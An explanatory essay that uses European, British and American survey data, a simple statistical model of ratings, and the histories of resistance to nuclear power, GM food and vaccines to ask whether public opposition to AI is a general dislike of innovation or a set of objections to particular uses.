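# Is opposition to AI a general dislike of innovation or a set of objections to particular uses?

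## What would distinguish a dislike of innovation from objections to particular uses?

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from declining to use a chatbot to campaigning against new data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. Some investors attribute it to a long-standing hostility to new technology, and call the opponents technophobes or Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The opponents usually answer that they object only to certain things that companies and governments do with AI. Both are claims about psychology, and survey researchers can test them once they have worked out what answers to expect if each were true.

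Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, made the broadest form of the accusation in a private lecture in San Francisco on 15 September 2025. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes recordings in which he describes the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI more capable than any human could wipe out humanity. David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, used the term more narrowly. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) quotes him on a podcast calling the expectation that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day".

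Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who accepts the name Luddite, gave NPR the standard reply in June 2026 when he said that real Luddites are "anti-technology being used to exploit people". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the charge of being anti-technology on the website of their 2025 book on superintelligent AI. Their page *Are you anti-technology?* lists technologies they publicly champion, including nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even defend the coal smoke of industrial London as a harm worth accepting. They argue that AI differs because its developers are risking the whole species, whereas most inventors risk their own lives or their customers'.

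Senator Bernie Sanders was also called a Luddite after he proposed halting construction of AI data centres, and he answered "I am not a Luddite", according to The Nation. He gave his reasons in a statement of 23 February 2026, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*: land and water use, electricity prices, the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and the chance that AI escapes human control.

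These people are partly addressing different questions. Friedberg was attacking a forecast about jobs, which someone who likes new technology could believe. Thiel was describing a disposition. The list that Yudkowsky and Soares give is direct evidence against his description, but only for the two of them and only by their own account. The label "Luddite" doesn't help to classify people either, because Friedberg uses it as an insult while some young New Yorkers have named their own group the Luddite Club, as Stening (2026) points out in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*

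### Three claims and their predictions

Opposition to AI could reflect any of three attitudes, the second of which is often overlooked. *General aversion to innovation* is a tendency to reject new technologies because they are new, regardless of what those technologies do. *Opposition to AI as such* is the rejection of AI across its uses by someone who may welcome other new technologies. *Selective concern* is an objection that depends on what a technology is used for, who uses it and what effect it has. We would expect people to give different answers depending on which attitude they hold.

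| Claim | Other new technologies | Different uses of AI | Changes in benefit, control or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aversion to innovation | Low ratings for most of them, at least while they are new | Low ratings throughout, with small gaps | Little effect from a better bargain; familiarity should help more |
| Opposition to AI as such | No fixed pattern, and possibly high ratings | Low ratings throughout, with small gaps | Little effect from benefits or control; a large effect from dropping the label "AI" |
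| Selective concern | High for some, low for others | Wide gaps between uses | Higher ratings when harm falls or people can refuse; wording matters when it changes what they think the use involves |

An aversion to novelty should fade as the novelty does, so a person's continued rejection of nuclear power, which has generated electricity since the 1950s, is weak evidence of such an aversion. Responses to different wordings are also hard to interpret, because a new description can change both the feeling a word arouses and the facts a respondent assumes. If people prefer "a program that helps doctors read scans" to "medical AI", they may dislike the term, or they may have pictured a machine replacing the doctor. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on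 how researchers frame the question, and that AI itself is a varied and shifting concept.

The selective-concern explanation has its own weakness, in that it is easy to defend whatever answers people give. Someone who rejects every use of AI can usually offer a reason for each, and a sceptic will suspect that the dislike came first and the reasons afterwards. Removing a stated reason would test this. Suppose a company offers to build a data centre that draws no water from the district and supplies its own electricity. If local opposition did not change, concerns about water and electricity were not sustaining it. That would still not prove a dislike of technology, since an opponent like Sanders would still have concerns about jobs and human control. But if opposition persisted after every stated reason had been removed, it could no longer be called selective.

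### Resistance before and after a judgement

Business researchers who study why new products fail drew a similar distinction before the current debate about AI. In *How to Overcome Pro-Change Bias*, Talke and Heidenreich (2014) criticized their field for mostly assuming that consumers are open to change and interested in evaluating new products. They wrote that consumers often reject an innovation without considering its potential at all.

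Heidenreich and Talke set out the distinction in detail in a later paper, *Consequences of mandated usage of innovations in organizations* (2020), about employees whose firms require them to use a new system. They define *passive resistance* as a general predisposition against innovations that takes effect as soon as a person hears of one. It comes from an inclination to resist change and satisfaction with things as they are. If it passes a threshold, which differs from person to person, the person never evaluates the product. They give the example of an employee who dislikes computers in general, is happy with the current software, and will see a replacement as a disturbance whatever its benefits.

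*Active resistance* comes later and is a judgment about one product. A person compares what the product seems to offer with what they expected, and a large enough shortfall creates barriers. Some barriers are functional, as when the product is too complicated or no better than what it replaces. Others are psychological, as when it conflicts with the person's values or habits, or seems too risky.

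Passive resistance roughly corresponds to general aversion, and active resistance to selective concern. The exception is satisfaction with the status quo, which can make passive resistance look selective. Someone who likes their doctor and hates the tax office may turn down an AI doctor and welcome an AI tax adviser without having thought about either system. Varied ratings are therefore good evidence against a blanket rejection of the new, but weaker evidence that people have examined each use. Opposition to AI as such could be passive or active, since it could be a reflex at the mention of the word or the conclusion of a long argument.

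Heidenreich and Talke also describe hostility that comes more from the situation than from the person or the product. When an organisation takes away the choice, they argue, the imposed option becomes less attractive and the old one more so, a response that psychologists call reactance. They mention the doctors at the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles who rebelled against a computerised system for ordering treatment and forced its withdrawal after the hospital had installed it across two-thirds of its 870 beds. Doctors work with advanced machinery every day, so a general fear of technology is an unlikely explanation. The paper reviews 36 articles and derives nine propositions, which it does not test, and its subject is employees, not the public. Still, many people encounter AI without having asked for it. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites*, a commentary of October 2025, complains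 that companies and states have drafted ordinary people into a technological race "without their consent". Such an objection should soften when people gain the power to refuse.

### A simple model of the ratings

Suppose researchers ask a group of people to rate several uses of AI from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with 5 as the neutral point. Each answer can be written as a sum:

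**rating = overall average + person effect + use effect + person-by-use interaction + noise**

The *person effect* is how far one respondent's ratings are above or below everyone else's across all the uses. The *use effect* is how far one use's ratings are above or below those of the other uses, averaged over respondents. The *interaction* is a respondent's unusual view of a particular use, and *noise* is whatever would change in the answers if the researchers asked the same question again a week later. The numbers below are invented, with interaction and noise set to zero.

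| | Reading medical scans | Translating letters | Sorting job applications | Tracking faces in the street | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Tom | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ruth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average for the use | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Ruth's average is 2 and the overall average is 5, so Ruth's person effect is −3. Medical scans average 7, so their use effect is +2. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, which is Ruth's rating for medical scans. The same arithmetic reproduces all the other ratings in the table.

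Ruth rates all four uses below the neutral point, so a commentator could fairly say that Ruth opposes AI wherever it appears. Yet Ruth ranks the uses in the same order as Ines and Tom, with the same four-point gap between the best and the worst. Ruth shows both general opposition and selective judgement. A survey that offered only "support" or "oppose" would record Ruth's opposition to all four uses but miss the differences between Ruth's ratings.

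The model also shows how much of the disagreement each part accounts for. The squared distances of the twelve ratings from the overall average of 5 add up to 86. Differences between people contribute 56 of that, or about 65%, and differences between uses contribute 30, or about 35%. In real data, those shares depend heavily on which uses the researchers list. Adding an autonomous weapon would probably increase the share for uses, while replacing the list with four similar office tasks would shrink it almost to nothing. The shares depend on the choice of respondents in the same way. A percentage of this kind therefore describes a particular set of people and a particular set of uses, not human nature in general.

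Suppose a hiring program once rejected Tom unfairly, and he rates the sorting of job applications at 1 instead of 5. Neither his usual ratings nor other people's ratings of that use explain so low a number. The low rating reflects an interaction, a selective concern that only Tom has, whereas the use effects reflect concerns that all three people share. Researchers cannot tell such an interaction from a mistaken answer if they have only one answer per question, so they have to ask again or ask several questions about the same use.

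Ruth's −3 is also ambiguous. It might reflect a dislike of everything new, a dislike of AI, or just a habit of choosing low numbers. Ratings of other technologies would help to separate these explanations. High ratings for a new vaccine and a new kind of reactor would rule out a general dislike of new things. If Ruth gives refrigerators only a 2, the habit is the more likely explanation.

### Why averages are not enough

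Most published polls report national averages or percentages, which cannot show whether the same people reject several technologies. Suppose half of a country's adults oppose nuclear power and half oppose genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes engineers have altered. The same half might oppose both, and that large group might be averse to innovation. It is also possible that every adult opposes exactly one of the two, so no one rejects both. If the two opinions are unrelated, a quarter of adults will oppose both by chance.

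Researchers need each respondent's answers about several technologies, because comparing countries can't show whether the same people oppose all of them. Nations with many opponents of nuclear power may also have many opponents of GM food, even if these are largely different people within each nation. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring individuals' views from group data.

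Researchers can use people's answers about two technologies to calculate a *correlation*, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely the two sets of answers move together. It is +1 if half the people oppose both technologies and the other half oppose neither, −1 if everyone opposes exactly one, and 0 if the opinions are unrelated. Correlations between real attitudes usually fall between the two extremes.

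A correlation across people doesn't show how high or low the average rating for each item is. In the invented table, the ratings for medical scans and face tracking correlate at exactly +1, because whoever is more favourable to one is more favourable to the other by the same amount. The four-point gap between the two uses doesn't affect the correlation. So one researcher can report that attitudes to all uses of AI are closely correlated, another that people accept some uses and reject others, and both can be right about the same data.

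When people's answers to many questions rise and fall together, researchers often infer a *latent factor*, an unobserved trait that would explain the pattern. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, which suggests that a general mathematical ability lies behind both. Statistical software estimates how strongly each answer tracks the supposed trait and gives each person a score. But researchers choose the trait's name, and the same pattern of answers can arise from a temperament, a shared belief or a way of filling in questionnaires.

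In *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, Livingston (2024) built an index of aversion to AI and tested it by seeing how well it predicted support for current and future uses of the technology. Livingston also found that people think of AI as distinct from algorithms, the fixed sets of rules that computers have long followed. People need a distinction like that to oppose AI as such. But part of the variation in their scores was associated with how risky they considered the areas where AI was in use, and a smaller part with how much they thought those areas called for subjective judgement. What looks like a general aversion to AI may therefore rest partly on beliefs about what could go wrong. An index made only of questions about AI also cannot distinguish people who distrust all new technology from people who distrust only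 AI.

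## How does AI compare with other technologies in the same surveys?

Surveys that ask about AI alongside other technologies offer a first test of whether the public dislikes innovation in general. If it does, it should give most of the technologies low ratings. Two large recent surveys allow this comparison, one in the European Union (EU) and eight other countries in autumn 2024 and one in the United Kingdom in 2025.

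### The European ranking

The polling company Verian interviewed 34,207 people in 35 countries between 12 September and 10 October 2024 for Special Eurobarometer 557, part of the EU's official series of opinion surveys. The European Commission published the results in *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025). Across the EU, 83% of people said that the overall influence of science and technology on society is positive, and 14% said it is negative. Interviewers also asked whether each of nine areas of technology would have a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on "our way of life in the next 20 years".

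| Technology | Expect a positive effect, EU, 2024 | Change since 2021, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energies | 87% | not asked in 2021 |
| Information and communication technology | 79% | −3 |
| Vaccines and combatting infectious diseases | 77% | −9 |
| Nanotechnology | 76% | +3 |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 73% | +2 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 67% | −3 |
| Space exploration | 65% | −4 |
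| Nuclear energy for energy production | 56% | +10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 55% | −6 |

Most people expect good from all nine technologies, but AI ranks last, 32 points behind renewable energy. Newness doesn't explain the order. Nuclear power is decades old and ranks second to last, while brain enhancement, which few people have encountered, is 17 points higher than nuclear power.

The ranking needs some caution, though, because some of the names sound more promising than others. "Vaccines and combatting infectious diseases" includes both a tool and its benefit, while "artificial intelligence" includes no purpose, so a respondent who likes AI in hospitals but dislikes it in police cameras has to give some sort of average answer. People who know little about nanotechnology may have assumed it would do good. The 45% who did not expect a positive effect from AI also include people who expected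 no effect or didn't know, so not all of them were hostile to it.

### Opposite movements since 2021

Between 2021 and 2024, opinions of different technologies moved in different directions. The share expecting good from nuclear energy rose from 46% to 56%, while the share for AI fell from 61% to 55% and the share for vaccines fell from 86% to 77%. If all these answers reflected one general attitude to technology, a more negative attitude would have lowered every figure, though perhaps by different amounts. The average for the eight items in both surveys fell by about one point, and the share who call the overall influence of science and technology positive fell by three points. General attitudes may have become slightly more negative, but most of the movement concerned particular technologies.

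Events could plausibly explain these changes. Energy prices in Europe rose sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave people a new reason to want nuclear power, and the Covid-19 pandemic made vaccination a political dispute. Between 2021 and 2024, AI became far more familiar as chatbots came into everyday use. That familiarity should have weakened any aversion to novelty, but AI's rating fell. This is only moderately good evidence against such an aversion, because the AI people had in mind in 2024 was different from the AI of 2021.

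The European Commission warns that all comparisons with 2021 need caution. Verian's predecessor used online questionnaires in some countries during the pandemic, so the survey method changed completely between 2021 and 2024 in ten member states, including Belgium, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden, and partly in five more. The largest falls for AI were in Luxembourg (15 points), Latvia and Ireland (14 each), which are all among the ten states where the method changed completely.

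By a rough calculation, the fifteen affected member states can account for at most about three of the six points that AI lost across the EU, because they hold about a fifth of the EU's population and no member state recorded a fall of more than 15 points for AI. The rest of the fall must come from countries where the method stayed the same. The evidence for a rise in support for nuclear energy is even stronger. Support rose by 21 points in France and 19 in Germany, where the method did not change, and their populations are large enough for those two rises alone to lift the EU average by more than six points.

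In the United States, support for different energy technologies has also moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,085 adults in spring 2025 and found that 59% favoured expanding nuclear power, 16 points more than in 2020. Support for expanding solar and wind power fell by more than ten points each over the same period, mostly because fewer Republicans favoured it. Both technologies were already well established in 2020, so party politics is a better explanation for the fall than a fear of new technology.

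These opposite movements count against the idea that opinion of AI fell because the public had turned against technology. They are weak evidence about whether some people have a lasting aversion to technology, because someone who has always distrusted new machines would give low ratings in both 2021 and 2024 and so contribute nothing to the change.

### Risks and benefits in the UK

For the British survey *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2025), the latest in a government-backed series that began in 2000, Ipsos asked people to weigh risks against benefits. A total of 5,281 people aged 16 or over completed the questionnaire between February and July 2025, most of them online. Two-thirds (67%) agreed that new technology is, on the whole, improving our lives, and 11% disagreed.

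Opinions of particular technologies differed much more. Ipsos' *The application of science* reports that 80% of those who answered the question about vaccination thought the benefits outweigh the risks, while 6% thought the reverse. For AI the figures were 33% and 36%. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025*, a magazine article on the findings, reports that 47% saw more risk than benefit in driverless vehicles, 37% in the use of animals in medical research and 31% in GM crops.

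It would be odd for people who fear novelty to single out these technologies, because scientists have experimented on animals for centuries and farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the 1990s. Ipsos groups AI with these long-standing controversies as a topic that divides the public. People judged driverless vehicles, which are a use of AI, more harshly than AI in general, so the label "AI" does not attract the worst rating even in this short list.

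Ipsos' *PAS Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact question. Respondents chose among five statements, from "Benefits far outweigh the risks" to "Risks far outweigh the benefits", with a middle option for rating them about the same. Ipsos asked about each topic only if people said they felt very, fairly or not very well informed about it. Anyone who felt "not at all informed" about AI, or had never heard of it, wasn't asked the AI question but might still have answered the one about vaccines.

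As a result, each percentage describes a slightly different set of people. The filter probably matters little for vaccination, which 66% felt well informed about, and more for driverless vehicles, where 35% did. If people who know nothing about a technology tend to be wary of it, these results overstate how favourable the public is.

Even with the filter, the 11% who disagree that new technology improves lives can hardly explain the 36% who see more risk than benefit in AI. For them to make up even half of those who see more risk, Ipsos would have had to exclude nearly four in ten adults from the AI question. Many who see more risk may have had no firm view of technology in general, since 22% of adults neither agreed nor disagreed that it improves lives, or did not know.

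Ignorance is not a good explanation either, because AI divided adults even though about half of them (49%) felt well informed about it, a higher share than for most of the 13 topics. Ipsos concludes that people's concerns are not simply a fear of the unknown, and that making them feel better informed may not build trust. These ratings are a poor measure of what people know, but a reasonable measure of whether a topic seems strange to them.

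Eurobarometer also covered the UK, and comparing its results with Ipsos' shows how much the form of the question matters. In autumn 2024, 55% of British respondents to Eurobarometer expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. A few months later, only 33% of Ipsos' respondents thought that its benefits outweigh its risks. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. It is easier to say that a technology will do some good than that the good will exceed the harm, and Ipsos also offered a middle option. Vaccines came far ahead of AI in both surveys, by 31 points in Eurobarometer and 47 in Ipsos, so comparing technologies within one survey is safer than comparing one technology across surveys.

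### Do the same countries favour AI, nuclear power and GM food?

If some countries were generally friendlier to technology, those that welcomed AI would usually welcome nuclear power too. The table shows European Commission figures for the share of people in six countries who expect each technology to have a positive effect.

| Country | Artificial intelligence | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 81% | 78% |
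| Malta | 69% | 49% |
| Denmark | 67% | 66% |
| Kosovo | 60% | 64% |
| France | 44% | 66% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 42% | 47% |

Opinions of AI and nuclear energy are about equally favourable in Türkiye, Denmark and Kosovo, and about equally unfavourable in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Maltese, by contrast, are the most favourable to AI in the EU but lukewarm about nuclear energy. The French are among the least favourable to AI, but their opinion of nuclear energy has improved more than that of almost any other country. Most of these countries stand out on one of the two questions, so the table shows which combinations occur but not how common each one is.

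Austrians and Romanians seem to come closest to being wary of technology in general. Only 45% of Austrians expect good from AI, 67% expect harm from nuclear energy, and they are evenly split on biotechnology and genetic engineering, with 43% expecting good and 43% expecting harm. But 73% expect good from information technology and 68% from nanotechnology.

Romanians gave the lowest ratings in the EU for seven of the nine technologies, from renewable energies (62%) to AI (40%), and AI is the only one for which the Commission reports more Romanians expecting harm than good. But Romanians were also the least likely people in the EU to agree that science and technology can threaten human rights (44%), so their low ratings may not reflect a national aversion to technology. They may expect technology to do less, good or bad, or may just be less inclined to agree with a pollster's statements.

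Eurobarometer asked about genetic engineering in general, so the best comparison with GM food comes from an older survey. Pew Research Center's *Publics express a mix of views on AI, childhood vaccines, food* (2020) reports a survey of 20 countries and territories, conducted before the pandemic and before chatbots were in wide use. Pew described AI to respondents as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors". Across the places surveyed, a median of 53% said that the development of AI had mostly been good for society, and 33% said that it had mostly been bad. Opinion of GM food was far worse. A median of 48% thought it unsafe to eat, 13% thought it safe, and 37% said they didn't know enough to judge.

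Some of the places most favourable to AI had doubts about other technologies. Most people approved of AI in Singapore (72%), South Korea (69%), India (67%), Taiwan (66%) and Japan (65%). Yet most Indians thought GM food unsafe, and only 55% rated the health benefits of childhood vaccines as high, compared with 84% of Swedes. In Japan, 61% rated the risk of side effects from childhood vaccines as medium or high, as did about half or more of people in South Korea and Singapore. The French were sceptical of both AI (37% favourable) and vaccines, but 64% thought the European Space Agency had been good for society.

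Eurobarometer's AI figures are nearly five years more recent than this survey's, but they cover none of the Asian places that were so favourable. France was still close to the bottom in 2024, with 44% expecting AI to have a positive effect. That is seven points above Pew's result, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that the French have become more favourable to AI. French opinion of AI stayed comparatively low while French opinion of nuclear energy rose considerably.

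Pew also looked at who held each view, and the groups mostly differed between technologies. People with more training in science were more likely to trust GM food and vaccines, but such training made little difference to opinions of AI. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties were more doubtful about vaccines, while politics had little to do with views of AI or GM food. The exception was gender, with women less favourable than men to AI in most places and more likely to think GM food unsafe in 12 of the 20. Similarly, Ipsos found that in Britain men, graduates and people with more connections to science in their daily lives were generally more likely to see benefits across the technologies on its list. This is some sign of a common element in views of different technologies, but it could be a difference in trust, knowledge or sensitivity to risk rather than a dislike of new things.

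### Unease about the pace of change

The best evidence for a more general unease comes from questions about science as a whole. Eurobarometer found that 63% of people in the EU agreed that science makes our ways of life change too fast, up six points from 2021, while only 17% disagreed. It also found that 56%, up four points, agreed that applications of science and technology can threaten human rights. Neither statement mentions AI or any other specific technology, so objections to particular products can't easily explain such high agreement.

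Many of these uneasy people still think well of science. Since 83% of people call its overall influence positive and 63% say it changes life too fast, at least 46% must believe both, because the two shares add up to 146%. People who hold both views may want a technology but prefer that it arrive more slowly.

The national figures also show no sign that countries uneasy about the pace of change are the ones that reject new technologies. Agreement that life changes too fast was highest in Greece (90%) and Cyprus (87%), where 88% and 89% expected good from information technology, among the highest shares in the EU. In Türkiye 82% agreed, and Turks were among the most enthusiastic respondents about AI, nuclear energy and genetic engineering. Denmark is more consistent with a link between unease and rejection, since only 43% agreed and Danes rated most technologies highly.

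The six-point rise is also less certain than the fall in support for AI. The largest increases in the EU were in Ireland (27 points), Estonia and Belgium (21 each), and the interview method had changed completely in all three. By the same calculation as before, the fifteen affected countries could account for more than four of the six points. In Ireland, agreement that scientific advances will make the Earth's natural resources inexhaustible also rose by 25 points. Since agreement rose for both a worry and a very optimistic claim, the new interview method is a more likely cause than a new anxiety.

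In Britain, unease about science and technology has mostly declined over the long term. Ipsos reports that the share of people who thought the harms of science outweighed its benefits fell from 32% in 1988 to 13% in 2025. More people agreed (42%) than disagreed (22%) that science and technology develop too fast for government to control them properly, but agreement has been roughly level since 2000, before smartphones and chatbots.

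The share of respondents confident that scientists thoroughly consider the risks of new technologies before use fell from 69% in 2019 to 55%. However, Ipsos switched from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires between the two surveys, and it advises caution in interpreting sudden changes.

In Britain, 49% of people with the most connections to science through study, work, family or leisure said that government cannot properly control the development of science, compared with 35% of those with the fewest connections. The most connected group was also more positive about technological change, so many of its members seem to doubt the government's competence more than the technology.

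### What the percentages leave open

In the EU, 87% of people expect good from renewable energy and 55% expect good from AI, so at least 32% must expect good from renewable energy but not from AI. That is about seven in ten of those who don't expect good from AI. The same calculation for information technology gives at least 24%, or just over half of them. Only 13% of people don't expect good from renewable energy, so no more than 13% can feel that way about all nine technologies. General rejection of new technology is therefore too rare to explain most doubts about AI.

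A milder aversion to new technology that varies in strength from person to person could still account for the percentages Eurobarometer found. Suppose the EU's adults were lined up from most to least averse. If the first 13% accepted none of the nine technologies, the next 8% accepted only renewable energy, and so on until the last 55% accepted all nine, the percentages would be exactly the same. One trait would explain every difference between people, and everyone unpersuaded by nuclear energy (44%) would be among the 45% unpersuaded by AI.

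But the published percentages for those two groups add up to only 89% of the population, so the groups might have no members in common. Measuring the overlap requires each respondent's individual answers.

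## Why did publics resist nuclear power, GM food and vaccines?

Engineers, officials and doctors have blamed opposition to nuclear power, GM food and vaccines on a fear of technology. All three disputes are older than the one over AI, so researchers have had decades to find out what people objected to and whether they changed their minds. If the opposition came from a dislike of novelty, it should have faded over that time and extended to other products of the same science.

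### Nuclear power

Americans liked nuclear power best when it was new. *Nuclear Cognition*, a review of research on nuclear attitudes that de Kirby and Nordhaus wrote to advise the technology's advocates, reports that surveys before 1977 consistently found 70–80% of Americans in favour. Support then fell steeply amid the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), a growing protest movement, cheaper oil and rising construction costs. Some surveys in the mid-to-late 1980s put it below 40%, about thirty years after the first commercial reactors opened. If Americans had opposed nuclear power because it was new, support would have started low and risen as they got used to it.

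Americans mostly associate nuclear power with weapons, waste and accidents. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, so the link with weapons is partly mistaken, but it has some basis in history. Calder Hall, the British plant that opened in 1956, produced both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

Operators and governments also gave people reasons to distrust them. The Soviet authorities admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. In 2002, nine years before the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the company that ran the plant admitted falsifying inspection records. People can distrust such an operator without having a strong opinion about nuclear reactors.

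Most people accept radiation when a doctor uses it. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that Americans judged nuclear power and its waste very dangerous but worried little about medical X-rays. The radiation is similar, but the patient gets an obvious benefit from an X-ray and usually trusts the person operating the machine.

De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that perceived benefits predict support for nuclear power better than perceived risks do, and that over the long run support has followed how scarce people think energy is. They also think that most opinions on the subject are weak. In a 2012 US survey, respondents chose "unsure" more than twice as often as any other answer. Both findings suit their advice that advocates should talk about benefits and spend less time rebutting fears, but the finding about benefits and scarcity also fits the recovery in European support after energy prices rose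 in 2022.

That recovery looks larger over a longer period. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) found that 32% of people in the EU expected nuclear energy to improve life over the next 20 years, while 37% expected it to make things worse. Pessimists outnumbered optimists even in France, which had the EU's largest nuclear programme, so living with reactors had not been enough to win people over. By 2024, on a similar question, 56% of people in the EU were optimistic, including most people in France. German support rose even while the country was closing its last three reactors.

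American support for nuclear power fell and rose again within fifteen years. Gallup found 62% support in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, and 49% in 2019, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology*. The recovery Pew measured, on a separate question about building more plants, came after 2020.

People are much less keen on a reactor nearby. In spring 2025, the British energy department, DESNZ (2025), found that 22% of UK adults would support a nuclear power station in their area and 37% would oppose it, down from 41% a year earlier. Opponents' main reasons were safety and security (74%) and radioactive waste (69%), much the same worries as in the 1970s. Fewer people opposed a local solar farm or onshore wind farm, but opposition to both rose over the same year, from 9% to 14% for solar and from 13% to 18% for wind.

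### GM food

GM food became a public controversy in Europe after the first cargoes of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States in 1996. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, helped to run the Eurobarometer surveys that followed the controversy. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports on the 1999 survey, in which interviewers asked 16,082 people whether each of seven applications of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

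Respondents strongly favoured genetic tests for inherited diseases, medicines such as insulin from modified bacteria, and bacteria that clean up oil slicks. They were neutral about GM crops and opposed GM food. They moderately supported cloning human cells to replace a patient's diseased ones, but opposed cloning animals such as sheep for milk used to make medicines, even though that purpose was also medical.

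Gaskell found three common patterns in the answers. *Supporters* thought an application useful, morally acceptable and free of risk. *Risk-tolerant supporters* saw a risk but wanted the application anyway. *Opponents* thought it useless, risky and morally unacceptable. The table shows opponents as a share of the people who fitted one of these patterns. It includes results that Gaskell and colleagues obtained in 2005.

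| Application | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 | Opponents, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited diseases | 7% | 8% | – |
| Medicines from modified bacteria | 9% | 13% | – |
| GM crops that resist insects | 21% | 34% | – |
| GM food | 39% | 53% | 58% |
| Gene therapy | – | – | 20% |
| Drugs tailored to a patient's genes | – | – | 10% |

These percentages exaggerate how many people had firm views. Only about half of respondents fitted any of the patterns, so the 58% who opposed GM food in 2005 were about 28% of those asked. The 2005 survey also covered 25 countries instead of 15. Still, only 27% of all respondents agreed that GM food should be encouraged, and in every year opposition to it was far higher than opposition to the medical uses.

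The applications that people considered less useful also seemed riskier and less moral to them. Gaskell concluded that usefulness is a precondition for support, and that the first GM foods failed because shoppers saw no benefit to themselves. The survey can't establish that this perception came before the opposition, because someone who disliked GM food for any reason might have called it useless, dangerous and wrong. Gene therapy is better evidence for Gaskell's view, because in 2005 people on average rated it as risky and still wanted it to go ahead.

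People could also accept research they had moral doubts about if it promised a medical benefit. Most Europeans in 2005 believed that an embryo is human immediately after conception, yet 59%, including many who held that belief, approved of embryonic stem cell research under tight regulation.

Novelty explains very little of this resistance. In 2005, about 80% of Europeans had heard of GM food and 27% had heard of drugs tailored to a patient's genes, yet GM food was the unpopular one. People who had heard of the tailored drugs, gene therapy or nanotechnology liked them better than people who had not, but having heard of GM food made no significant difference to support for it.

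Distrust of the institutions involved also explains only part of the resistance. Between 1999 and 2005, Europeans' trust in industry and its scientists rose substantially, as did their optimism about biotechnology in general. But support for GM food rose in most of the older EU member states only until 2002, then fell again. Gaskell and colleagues traced the fall to there being fewer risk-tolerant supporters, people who saw a danger but thought the product was worth it.

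Views of GM food have stayed negative in much of Europe. They were still entrenched in the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, according to the news site Nanowerk. In *What Germans think about technology* (2026), a survey for Germany's national academy of engineering, acatech, 2,009 people rated the usefulness and risk of various technologies from 0 to 10. Genetically modifying crops scored 4.1 for usefulness and 6.7 for risk, the worst result on the list and almost the same as in 2025. Younger people rated its usefulness at 5.3 and people over 65 at 3.5, so German opinion may soften as generations change.

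### Vaccines

Vaccination has had organised opponents since the nineteenth century, and compulsion was one of their main objections. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853 and fined parents who refused. After decades of protest, including a march by tens of thousands in Leicester in 1885, Parliament allowed conscientious objectors to opt out in 1898. Some protesters wanted only the right to refuse, while others rejected vaccination itself, often because they thought it contaminated a healthy body.

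Most later disputes concerned a particular vaccine. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Meanwhile, uptake of MMR among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% to about 80%, while uptake of the other routine infant vaccines stayed above 90%. Many parents who feared MMR did not reject vaccines in general; they asked for separate injections against the three diseases.

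In 2013, after reports of side effects, Japan's government stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Uptake among girls fell from about 70% to less than 1%, but parents kept vaccinating their children against measles. The government resumed its recommendation in 2022.

The best evidence that people are wary of new things comes from the Covid-19 vaccines, several of which used messenger RNA, a technique few people had heard of. In repeated polls by KFF, a US health research organisation, the share of Americans who wanted to "wait and see" fell from 39% in December 2020 to 10% in June 2021, as millions of other people took the vaccine without obvious harm. The share who would "definitely not" take it stayed at about 14%. So for many people a dislike of novelty was real but brief, and those who kept refusing must have had some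 other reason or a much stronger aversion.

People were selective about later doses too. By May 2023, about 81% of Americans had taken at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, but only 17% had taken the updated booster. At least 64% therefore accepted the technology once but skipped a newer version. Many had already caught the virus or no longer feared it, so skipping the booster did not necessarily mean opposing it.

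Confidence in vaccines in general has fallen since the pandemic. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in 2023 that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines had declined in 52 of the 55 countries it examined. The Eurobarometer rating of vaccines has also fallen since 2021. Measles vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25.

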